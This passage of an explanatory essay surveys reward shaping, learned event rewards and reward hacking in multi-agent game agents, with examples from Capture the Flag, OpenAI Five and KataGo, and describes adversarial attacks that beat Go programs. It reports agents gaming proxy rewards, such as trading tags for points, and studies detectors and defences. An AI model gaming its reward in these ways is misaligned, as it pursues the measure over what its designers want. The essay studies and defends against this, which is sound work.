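Players who randomise cause the same problem even when the rules involve no chance. Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The second pays the first 3 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. At equilibrium, each shows heads a quarter of the time. If the 3 becomes a 2, the outcomes keep their order, but each player now shows heads a third of the time at equilibrium. So the theorem does not hold when opponents randomise, which is a serious restriction in competitive games, where good play often has to be unpredictable.

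A neural network is also unlikely to achieve exact agreement. In the ARMS experiments, each round of reward learning used 8,192 pairs of 16-step stretches, and the training loss only encouraged the network to order each pair correctly. An agent with five actions has about 10¹⁷⁹ possible action sequences in a 256-step episode. Getting nearly all of them right may not be enough, because policy training searches for whatever the network rewards most, including sequences it rewards too highly by mistake.

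When the true score is the match outcome, all wins rank equally, so an equivalent reward must also give every win the same total, whether the agent picked up three flags or ten. It can reward a promising pick-up early only if later rewards bring that match's total into line with other wins. A table with a fixed positive reward for each pick-up cannot do this in general. The theorem is a reasonable motivation for learning from rankings, but it doesn't guarantee that the rewards such methods produce in practice will leave the best strategies unchanged.

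### What the guarantee leaves open

Potential-based shaping has a much firmer guarantee, but it concerns the best policies and gives little information about how agents reach them. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that shaping a Q-learning agent's reward has the same effect as adding the potential Φ(s) to its initial estimates of return, so the potential acts as a first guess that experience gradually corrects. Given the same experience, the shaped agent and the agent with adjusted initial estimates make the same updates, and under the usual rules for choosing actions they also behave alike.

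The choice of potential is a guess that can speed up learning or slow it down. Lu and colleagues note that the ideal potential is the value function at equilibrium, because the agent could then compare actions by their immediate shaped reward alone. But the agent is still trying to learn that function. The gain can also be small. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tested a humanoid robot, potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, although they were much less sensitive to the scale of the reward.

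With several learners, a first guess can also determine where they end up. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two Q-learning agents. The first agent chose between a safe option worth 9 and a risky one. After the risky choice, both agents picked one of two actions, and received 10 if they matched or −10 if they didn't. The game has three equilibria: playing safe, and matching on either action. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times for 100,000 episodes:

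| Added reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match, 72% of the time |
| Potential that favours matching | To match, 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours a mismatch | To play safe |
| Bonus of 30 for a mismatch, not in potential form | To mismatch |

The misleading potential could not make a mismatch an equilibrium, but it led the agents to the worse of the existing equilibria. They settled there after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for agents without shaping, so fast convergence did not indicate a good result. The ordinary bonus did more harm because it changed the game itself. Its reward of 30 for a mismatch outweighs the loss of 10.

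A theorem about optimal policies also offers little assurance if training stops early. Two agents with different potentials may play very differently after the same number of matches, and a large network may never reach an optimal policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that invariance does not determine how much shaping affects learning in a finite time, or whether it helps or hurts.

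### Turning a learned reward into a potential

A designer can guarantee that a learned reward leaves the best strategies unchanged by training a network to score states and rewarding the agent with the discounted change in that score. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for simulated football in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They drew each game state as an image and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to measure how well it fitted an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". They used this measure as the potential, set it to zero for the final state, and added the resulting reward to the game's own.

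Ma and colleagues report a higher win rate and play closer to human common sense, which was their main aim. The theorem limits the second result, because an odd-looking strategy that wins more often than a sensible one still has the higher return after shaping. The potential can influence what agents learn first and which equilibrium they reach, but a designer who wants them to prefer good-looking football to winning has to change the objective and give up the guarantee.

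An outer loop would also keep changing the potential, whereas the early proofs assumed that a state's potential never changes. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) removed this assumption by showing that the sum still cancels if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same as the potential added when it arrived. Suppose carrying the flag has a potential of 1 when the agent picks it up, and the outer loop raises this to 3 before the agent drops it. Adding 1 at the pickup and subtracting 3 at the drop would leave an unintended penalty of 2. Changing the potential only between matches avoids the problem. *MARS-RA* (2026) relies on changing potentials to reward teammates according to contribution scores that evolve during training.

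For Capture the Flag, the discount would cause the largest problem. The match outcome would have to return to the inner loop, since a potential has no lasting effect without it. But at a discount factor of 0.99, the difference in value between a win and a loss is tiny, and shaping would not change it. The guarantee would therefore preserve an objective that barely distinguishes winning from losing. A higher discount factor would bring back much of the noise, unless the potential was already a good guide.

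The outer loop would also lose some of its freedom, because a potential can help an agent find the best policy but cannot give a limited agent a different objective that happens to suit its weaknesses. In the worm experiment, the bonus for revisiting neglected places provided such an objective. The event table also allowed such objectives, so only the outer loop's selection on match results tied the table to winning.

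## Does selection on wins correct a bad internal reward?

The Capture the Flag agents' event rewards could favour a losing style of play, so the agents' success depended on the outer loop removing bad reward tables. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern argues that selection on real results will eventually do this.

Gwern compares the agent to a company. Bankruptcy is a reliable sign that a company did something wrong, but it comes late and doesn't show which decision was at fault. Companies therefore rely on internal measures, such as the number of daily users. These give quick feedback but can mislead, and a company that follows a misleading measure for long enough goes bankrupt. In Capture the Flag, event rewards correspond to daily users and match results to bankruptcy. An agent that collects points while neglecting its defence will lose matches, and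 a copy of a better agent will replace both the agent and its reward table.

The argument only works under certain conditions, which Gwern discusses for companies and cultures. Survivors have to copy themselves accurately, and companies can't, since a new division often lacks whatever made its parent successful. Selection also has to happen often and depend on the trait in question. A culture can last for thousands of years, and its survival has little to do with whether its folk remedies work, so useless remedies persist. The Capture the Flag agents met the first two conditions much better, because a network and 13 numbers can be copied exactly and weak agents could copy strong ones every 1,000 matches or so. But selection acted on whole agents, whose results may have depended only slightly on any one reward weight.

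### How more training can make results worse

A flawed internal reward often helps at first and does harm later. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern geometrically. An agent's expected return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, weighted by the rewards. The agent can't change these frequencies freely, because doing more of one thing eventually means doing less of another.

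Suppose an agent divides its time between attacking, tagging opponents and standing idle. If x is the share of time it spends attacking and y the share it spends tagging, let the true return be 3x + y and the internal return 2x + 3y. The agent starts out idle, and training moves it in whatever direction raises the internal return fastest:

| Stage of training | Attacking (x) | Tagging (y) | Internal return | True return |
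|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No idle time left | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

At first the agent can both tag and attack more, so its internal and true returns rise. Once it has no idle time left, it can only tag more by attacking less. It does so because tagging has the higher internal reward, and its true return falls.

Selection on results could correct this. Suppose a mutation cuts the reward for tagging from 3 to 2.4. Tagging still gives a higher reward than attacking, but by less, so the agent gives up attacking more slowly and does better in the meantime. If other agents copy it and a second cut follows, the reward for tagging falls to 1.92, below the reward for attacking. Training then leads the agent to attack constantly, for a true return of 3.

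To find out how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards in small grids, trees and other simple environments. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and the fall was less likely when the two rewards were similar. Rewards that evolution has already selected should be better than random ones, so this figure is not an estimate for them.

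Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping training in time. It treats the two rewards as arrows and requires an upper limit on the angle between them, where an angle of 0 means they rank all policies in the same order. Training stops when the gain in proxy return per unit of change in behaviour falls below a threshold, which is the length of the proxy's arrow times the sine of the angle. In the example above, if x and y are the coordinates, the angle is about 38 degrees and the threshold is 2.2. The gain is 3.6 while the agent reduces its idle time and 0.7 once it starts replacing attacks with tags, so the rule stops training at the peak of 1.8.

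In the experiments, the stopping rule prevented every fall in true return. But it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any plausible true reward might begin to fall. An outer loop can be less cautious because it measures the true result directly.

### Why no event table is safe

Evolution would have an easier job if it could find a table that never rewards worse play. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined when such a proxy exists. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

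J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, a switch from one policy to the other can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot never chooses at random, but hackable if it can. Always cleaning just the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1, while cleaning the attic half the time and no other room has a return of 0.5 under both. Switching from the kitchen to the attic therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

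Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions:

*If a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it.*

A set contains an open set if it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return, and two rewards are equivalent if they put all policies in the same order. The theorem applies to the set of all policies and to the set of policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the best, so ignoring bad policies doesn't help.

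The reasoning is simplest for agents that can toss a weighted coin before a match and remember the result. Suppose the internal reward and the match outcome agree on the best and worst policies, and both scales run from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A third policy scores 0.8 on the internal reward but 0.6 on match outcomes. An agent that plays the best policy with probability 0.7 and the worst one otherwise scores 0.7 on both. Switching from this mixture to the third policy raises the internal score but lowers the match score. Such a switch is impossible only if every policy has the same score on both scales, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

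Potential-based shaping added to the true reward meets this standard, but a Capture the Flag event table does not. The fighter earns 36 points and loses, while the runner earns 32 and wins, so they are the kind of pair in the definition. Mutation can make such pairs rarer or harder for training to reach, but it can't eliminate them.

The theorem does not apply to a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a set always has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. This matters for the outer loop because it compares only 30 agents at a time. A table might rank all 30 in the same order as their match results, yet stop doing so as soon as the inner loop changes one of them.

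A hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking, because training may never reach the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues say their definition may be too strict for this reason. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine cases.

### A weaker definition

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a useful definition of reward hacking should include a threshold for the true reward. They start from a trusted reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the reference policy had. In the example of attacking and tagging, the final policy is better than an idle reference, but it counts as hacking if the reference is the agent at its peak.

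Selection on wins comes close to enforcing this definition. If training on a new table makes an agent much weaker, it will fall behind similar agents, and one of them will replace it. A designer can also try to repair the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the rewards its method produces are not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

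A return below the reference may be poor without being catastrophic. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that theoretical work on flawed objectives rarely distinguishes the two. They propose two reference points. Baseline value is the return if nobody deploys the agent, and orthogonal value is the return from a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. If these are 100 and 0, a robot that knocks over a vase might lower the return only to 99, while one that undoes most of what people have built might lower it to 10, which would be close to a catastrophe.

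### What selection misses during training

Selection acts only on what happens in training matches. If an event almost never affects who wins, its reward weight will drift with each mutation. Suppose a bad weight makes an agent abandon its base in a situation that arises once in 10,000 matches. Even if this always turned a win into a loss, it would lower the agent's win rate by only 0.01 percentage points. On a different kind of map, the same situation might arise in every match.

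In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) saw a similar problem in a simulated penalty shootout. Kickers that trained with the ball always in the same place learned to kick only from there. Selecting on wins in those matches would not have revealed the weakness. DeepMind's agents were better protected because their maps changed every match. Jaderberg and colleagues also found that agents trained in teams of two could play in teams of other sizes, so any drift in their weights didn't stop them from adapting to a new team size.

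Match results are also noisy. If an agent wins about half its matches, the standard error of its measured win rate is 5 percentage points after 100 matches and 1 point after 2,500. Suppose two agents play only each other, with no draws, and one has a slightly worse internal reward that lowers its true chance of winning to 49% or 45%. It would still be ahead this often:

| Matches | Standard error | Ahead, if its true chance is 49% | Ahead, if its true chance is 45% |
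|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 42% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 1 point | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 2% | under 0.1% |

The 1,000 matches between mutations are therefore enough to detect a seriously bad reward, but a slightly bad one would look like an improvement about a quarter of the time. The noise was probably worse in Capture the Flag, because an agent's results also depended on a teammate. And if an agent copied only opponents that would beat it at least 70% of the time, a one-point disadvantage would never trigger copying by itself, so small errors could build up in several weights before selection acted on them.

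A third problem is that a reward table gets credit for the network that agents copy along with it. In the attacking and tagging example, an agent at its peak of 1.8 would beat a beginner that is still mostly idle, even if the beginner had the better table. The beginner would then copy both the stronger network and the worse table. The harm might appear only after many more matches, and by then the worse table could have spread to the whole population.

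A better test of two reward tables would be to train copies of the same network on each and compare their match results, but this would take much more computation per comparison. DeepMind's 2019 football agents did part of this, since an agent could copy another's network without copying its whole reward table.

### What it misses after training

The outer loop usually stops when training ends, whereas a company can go bankrupt at any time. The two professional testers who learned to beat DeepMind's agents played against a fixed pair, so losing could not change the agents' rewards or behaviour. If a designer kept the inner loop running without the outer one, the agents could adapt, but nothing would stop them from over-optimising a flawed reward.

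Monitoring could replace some of the lost protection. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built automatic detectors and tested them on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. About 78% of the flagged episodes were real cases of hacking, and the detectors found about 82% of all cases. The researchers' countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6% but lowered performance by 9.1%. Some of the detectors compare the proxy with a measured true objective, so a designer would still have to record match results after training.

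Even if selection never stopped, it would protect only the match outcome. In their penalty shootout, Bansal and colleagues gave the defender 1,000 points for a successful defence. They added 500 if it had touched the ball and another 500 if it was still standing at the end, because this made the defending look more realistic, so they evidently wanted more than wins. An outer loop that counted only successful defences would not have favoured these bonuses unless they also helped the defender win.

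Skalse and colleagues make this point more generally. If a designer's broad values are the true reward and success at a narrow task is the proxy, then by their theorem the two are hackable unless they rank every policy in the same order. The outer loop can bring the internal reward closer to the match outcome without bringing that outcome closer to the designer's values.

### Fading out the dense reward

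If the internal reward is useful mainly to beginners, a designer can remove it once the agents can play. Bansal and colleagues did this with simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" that raced, wrestled in a sumo ring and took penalties. At step t, the agent received

αs + (1 − α)R at the end of the match, and αs at every other step,

where s is a dense reward for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and R is usually 1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss. The factor α fell steadily from 1 to 0 over 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 rounds for penalties. The dense reward was typically present for only the first 10% to 15% of training.

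The researchers compared these agents with others that received both the dense reward and the match outcome throughout training. Over 800 games at each of several points in training, the agents with the fading reward won clearly more often in sumo and penalties. Without fading, the sumo agents only learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring, the defenders learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of shooting. So adding the match outcome to a dense reward was not enough to make agents play mainly to win. *CompetEvo* (2024) uses the same kind of linear fade for fighting agents.

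*Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) measured the effect of moving towards the match outcome in stages. The middle stage used a sparse reward based on how many cities a team owned, which was closely related to winning:

| Training | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|
| Win or loss only | 0% |
| Dense reward only | 50% |
| Dense reward, then cities | 85% |
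| Dense reward, then cities, then win or loss | over 90% |

The win rate had levelled off at 50% with the dense reward and rose quickly to 70% after the switch to cities, so longer training doesn't explain the improvement. The agents needed the dense reward to get started, but it also limited how good they could become.

Fading out the event rewards in Capture the Flag would leave an agent with almost nothing to learn from at the discount of 0.99 used there. Fading can also remove a reward that makes up for an agent's permanent limits, such as the bonus that helped the forgetful agent in the worm experiment.

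An outer loop could set how much to fade each reward. This wasn't possible in Capture the Flag because the inner loop had no reward for winning. DeepMind's football agents did have rewards for scoring and conceding, and the relative weight of their reward for moving towards the ball fell. Selection seems to have partly faded out a reward meant for beginners without a schedule, which is some of the better evidence for Gwern's argument.

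### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can also penalise the agent for departing too far from a policy that already works. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compare two ways of doing this. Both assume that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward under the reference policy. Occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), a method from Laidlaw and colleagues, maximises

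J − √(1 − r²) × √D.

Liu, Sun and Zheng instead consider every true reward with that correlation and maximise the return under the worst of them:

rJ − √(1 − r²) × √(D − J²).

- J is the new policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- D measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the reference. For each action in each situation, it takes the new frequency divided by the old one, subtracts 1 and squares the result. D is the average of these squares, weighted by the old frequencies.

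Suppose a reference policy in Capture the Flag spends a quarter of its time on each of four activities. The internal reward is 1 for tagging and for fetching flags, and −1 for waiting and for wandering. With r = 0.6, two new policies compare as follows:

| New policy | J | D | ORPO score | Worst-case true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half tagging, half fetching flags | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Tagging only | 1 | 3 | −0.39 | −0.53 |

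Constant tagging earns the same internal reward as a mix of tagging and fetching flags, but it is much riskier. The correlation could come mostly from fetching flags, in which case tagging might be worth less than the average activity. An agent that does both avoids this risk, because the correlation guarantees that the two activities are valuable on average. The reference policy scores 0 under both methods, so neither method would choose constant tagging over it.

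Liu, Sun and Zheng tested their method in five simulated settings, including traffic control, pandemic response and language model training. The method had better worst-case returns than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. Part of ORPO's disadvantage came from poor estimates of how far the policy had moved, since training the estimator more thoroughly improved ORPO too.

These guarantees hold only where the reference policy provides evidence. If a new policy reaches situations the reference never encountered, the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. This is a serious problem in a game where agents start as beginners, because nearly all expert play lies outside a beginner's experience. The method is better suited to improving an agent that already plays well. The designer also has to choose r, and Liu, Sun and Zheng know of no principled way to choose it. They tried several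 values in each setting and settled on ones between 0.3 and 0.9.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces rewards where value estimates disagree or where people judging the agent's behaviour disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests with simulated judges. The method assumes that disagreement accompanies errors in the reward, so it would not correct a mistake that all the judges shared.

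These methods are perhaps more cautious than necessary for winning itself, because a designer can measure match results directly. They may be more useful for the parts of the intended objective that the score doesn't measure. For example, a reference policy trained to imitate fair human players would discourage an agent from winning in ways that no fair player would use, but it would also discourage new strategies that are fair.

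## What changes when the opponents are learning too?

When the opponents are learning too, the connection between an internal reward and winning changes during training. The remedies for a bad internal reward mostly treat that connection as fixed. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating the other players as part of the environment is correct while they stay fixed, but incorrect when every agent is changing at once during training.

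### The value of an event depends on the opponents

Suppose a Capture the Flag agent can concentrate either on fetching the enemy flag or on guarding its own base. Some opponents wander around and others attack, and the agent's chance of winning depends on which kind it meets:

| | Wandering opponents | Attacking opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the flag | 80% | 40% |
| Guard the base | 50% | 60% |

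When a share p of opponents attack, fetching wins with probability 0.8 − 0.4p and guarding with probability 0.5 + 0.1p, so fetching is better as long as p is below 0.6. Early in training p might be 0.2, and a reward table that rewards pick-ups more than defence would steer the agent towards fetching, which wins 72% of matches, compared with 52% for guarding. Once p has risen to 0.8, the same table still steers the agent towards fetching, which now wins 48%, compared with 58% for guarding. The table became wrong because the opponents learned to attack, possibly by training on the same table.

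An outer loop can follow such changes, but only with a delay, and the opponents keep changing in the meantime. In DeepMind's For The Win (FTW) system, a mutation changed a weight by 20%, and an agent could mutate at most once every 1,000 matches. If a pick-up is worth 2 and a defensive event 1, the pick-up's weight must fall four times to drop below the defensive event's. That takes at least 4,000 matches unless the agent copies a lower weight from another agent.

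FTW's weights did move in the direction of this example, with the reward for pick-ups falling and the penalty for enemy captures growing during training. But a designer may not always need to adjust the weights. OpenAI's system OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), team members wrote its reward at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game, using about 20 signals such as gold, deaths and damage to buildings. They made only minor changes to the reward over ten months of training, and the system beat the reigning world champions 2–0.

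The reward did vary within each match. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, so gold collected after half an hour counted 22% as much as gold collected at the start. Without this correction, training would have concentrated on the late game, because heroes grow much stronger during a match and collect more rewards later.

### How both teams can profit from points

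One team's win is the other's loss, but both teams can collect points. Under Quake's default scheme, a player gets 1 point for tagging an opponent and loses none for being tagged, so two opponents who take turns tagging each other both gain points.

They can gain even more if one picks up the other's flag and the other tags the carrier and returns the flag. The first player gets 1 point and the second gets 3. After they swap roles and repeat this, each has 4 points. If the whole exchange takes 30 seconds, ten fit into a match, and each player finishes with 40 points even though the match ends 0–0. That is more than the 32 points of the hypothetical runner who captured four flags and won.

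The players can fall into this pattern without agreeing to it. A tagged agent loses only the time it takes to walk back, so it has little reason to dodge, and every easy tag rewards the opponent for staying close. In self-play, the same network controls both sides, so training can reinforce the pattern on both at once.

In FTW's learned tables, the penalty for being tagged apparently started out equal to the reward for tagging, so players initially gained nothing overall by exchanging tags. But the two weights could mutate separately. If the reward rose by 20% and the penalty stayed the same, each player would gain a little from every exchange. Jaderberg and colleagues charted the reward for tagging, which roughly doubled, but not the penalty for being tagged, so it is unclear whether exchanging tags came to give players a net reward.

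In *Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018), OpenAI subtracts the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that all ten rewards add up to zero. The aim was to prevent the agents from "finding positive-sum situations" (OpenAI, 2018), in which both teams gain. The subtraction also helps agents learn to defend. If destroying a tower earns the attackers a reward, it now reduces the defenders' reward by the same amount, so they do better by protecting the tower.

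Here is the same rule in Capture the Flag, when red player A and blue player B tag each other once:

| | A | A's teammate | B | B's teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tags B | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B tags A | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| Total | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Each team's total is now zero, so the teams no longer gain. But A and B still gain half a point each at their teammates' expense, so the subtraction alone does not remove the incentive if each agent trains on its own reward.

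OpenAI Five had a second rule that happens to help with this. A number τ, which OpenAI called team spirit, set how much the heroes shared:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team's average reward.

In the training run described in the 2018 note, τ rose from 0.2 to 0.97. That change would cut A's gain from the exchange from 0.4 to 0.015. OpenAI raised τ for a different stated reason. It started low so that beginners could learn from the results of their own actions, and rose so that they would later play for the team.

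Even a zero-sum reward can favour a losing team. The hypothetical fighter earned 36 points, mostly from tags and pick-ups, but lost 1–2. The fighter's teammate gets 5 points for the fighter's one capture, which brings their team to 41. If the opponents earned points only for their two captures and the pick-ups before them, they have 24 in total. Subtracting 24 from 41 still leaves the losing team 17 points ahead.

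Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the reward note describes agents trading rewards, so the subtraction may have been a precaution. The surest protection is to reward only the match result. Berner and colleagues trained a version on wins and losses alone with a discount of 0.99996, at which a result 20,000 steps away keeps about 45% of its weight. It learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently but needed much more play than the version with dense rewards. In a simpler one-on-one form of the game, OpenAI found that training on wins and losses was about ten times slower and produced a semi-professional-level agent, weaker than its best one. These results strengthen the suspicion that the outcome-only agent in Capture the Flag failed partly because of its discount of 0.99.

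### How the testers beat the agents

Opponents can also learn an agent's habits. The two professional testers learned to beat a fixed pair of FTW agents by avoiding the agents' preferred routes. Jaderberg and colleagues let the testers talk to each other and chose a map the agents had not trained on. The testers drew maps of the agents' routes during exploratory matches, and after six hours they were winning consistently.

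When the map changed with every match, as it had in training, the testers won 25% of matches and drew 6.3%, so the agents won almost 69%. According to the preprint's main text, the testers had practiced for twelve hours by this point, presumably including the first six.

The testers needed repeated matches against the same agents on the same map to find the weakness, so the main tournament, with its new maps and changing teams, was unlikely to reveal it. Two testers and one map are a small sample, but they show that a pair of agents can be much stronger than most people and still have habits that a patient opponent can exploit.

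The internal reward could be making play predictable, since an agent with a high reward for pick-ups might always take the quickest route to the flag. But play can also be predictable when the reward is exactly right and only the policy is wrong. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads 60% of the time will lose 60% of rounds to an opponent who notices, for an average loss of 0.2 points per round if each round is worth one point. This loss is the policy's exploitability, which in a zero-sum game is how much more the best possible opponent wins against the policy than against equilibrium play.

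### Superhuman Go programs have the same weakness

The best programs for the board game Go, by comparison, don't depend on event rewards. KataGo, the strongest publicly available one, trains by playing against itself. Its network learns from the results of those games to estimate the chance of winning, and it learns to choose moves by imitating a search that uses these estimates.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could run the copy's network to predict its replies but could not see its weights. They first played weaker versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as their own play improved.

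The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then blocked such passes and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched program at 4,096 search steps per move, where the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Without the patch, KataGo still lost 72% of games at ten million search steps.

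Both attackers lose to amateurs, so they did not win by playing Go well. Human experts have learned to use the ring attack without help from a computer.

KataGo remains formidable against ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played it three times with a two-stone head start. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the head start was worth about 17 points, and Shin lost the first game badly before winning the second. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that he also won the third, taking the match 2–1. A month later, the Go champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could beat top programs with deliberately chaotic moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes Ke as calling this a bug in the program rather than a win by real strength.

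Exploitable play is therefore not enough to show that an agent trained on a bad proxy, since the testers could also have won if the reward table were good. To test whether the proxy was at fault, researchers could train a second population on match results with a suitable discount, and give testers the same six hours against each population.

### Attempts to defend the Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, which was to start a small share of self-play games from positions with ring attacks. In the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Both defences worked well against attackers that KataGo had already met, but new attackers could still win:

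| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, later version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Long ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

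The two attackers that beat the nine-round defence needed under 5% and 26% of the computation used to train the defended program. People find the different rings about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo did not generalise well from one to another.

The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program reached professional level but still lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore ruled out the type of network as the cause, and suspect self-play itself. An agent that only meets an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may have little reason to explore, so it can settle on a way of judging positions that fails badly on unusual ones.

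### Does competition punish agents that chase points?

Learning opponents might also correct a bad internal reward. If an agent collects tags and leaves its base open, an opponent can capture its flag, and even Quake's own points reward doing so. If the agent's reward table penalizes enemy captures, the agent then loses reward immediately, before selection acts on its lost matches. Against a scripted opponent that never attacked, the same agent could collect points indefinitely.

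OpenAI Five provides the best evidence for this view. Its reward included gold, but OpenAI observed that it gave up opportunities to collect gold in order to group its heroes and attack towers. It also repeatedly gave up the safer side of its own territory to gain control of its opponents' safer side, as professional teams did. (The long discount probably helped too, because it gave distant gains more weight.)

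In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against the system for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, and 99.0% when the 3,140 games that the humans abandoned are excluded. Only 29 teams beat it, winning 42 games between them. If training the system to earn points had left an obvious weakness, more teams would probably have found it.

However, competition can correct a mistake only if some opponent exploits it. If every agent in a population trades tags instead of going for the flag, all their matches end in draws, and the outer loop can't use their ratings to select between them. An agent that goes for the flag would break this pattern, and in Capture the Flag one would probably appear soon. The ring attack in Go is harder to find because it requires a long sequence of strange moves that otherwise lose. KataGo trained on the right objective against an opponent that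 was always equally strong, yet it kept an error that can lose it the game.

### Training against varied opponents

A more varied set of opponents is more likely to include one that punishes a given mistake. In matching pennies, an agent that always plays to beat the latest version of itself keeps switching between heads and tails. If it instead plays to beat the average of all its earlier versions, its choices gradually approach an even mix. OpenAI Five used a partial form of this idea to avoid what OpenAI called "strategy collapse", playing 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions.

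Varying the training conditions can also help. OpenAI's early one-on-one agent beat scripted opponents but was confused by humans until OpenAI randomised properties such as the units' health and speed during training. Later, one test player kept beating the agent, but began to lose after OpenAI increased the randomisation. This is encouraging, but the result comes from a single player, and OpenAI does not report how the agent would have done after the same amount of extra training without the added randomisation.

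The Capture the Flag experiments compared self-play with training in a population, using the same Quake points for both. In a test without opponents, two agents from the population collected 14 flags a match, while two agents trained by self-play collected 9. Some of this gain may have come from automatic tuning of the training settings, which only the population had. A test without opponents also cannot show whether the agents became harder to exploit.

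The Go defences are a more direct test, and their results are less encouraging. In the nine-round defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against an attacker. Each round brought a new attacker, but they all used some form of ring, so they were not very different from one another. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defences need more diversity in training and must generalise better from the attacks they include. Designers could also train a fresh attacker against the finished agents before relying on them, which would at least reveal weaknesses that take little effort to find.

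### Rewards meant to change the game

Designers sometimes want an equilibrium that the original game lacks. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player a reward of 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3. Potential-based shaping cannot make cooperation an equilibrium because it leaves the game's equilibria unchanged, so the internal reward has to change what the players prefer.

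Inequity aversion, an idea from economics, does this by penalising unequal results:

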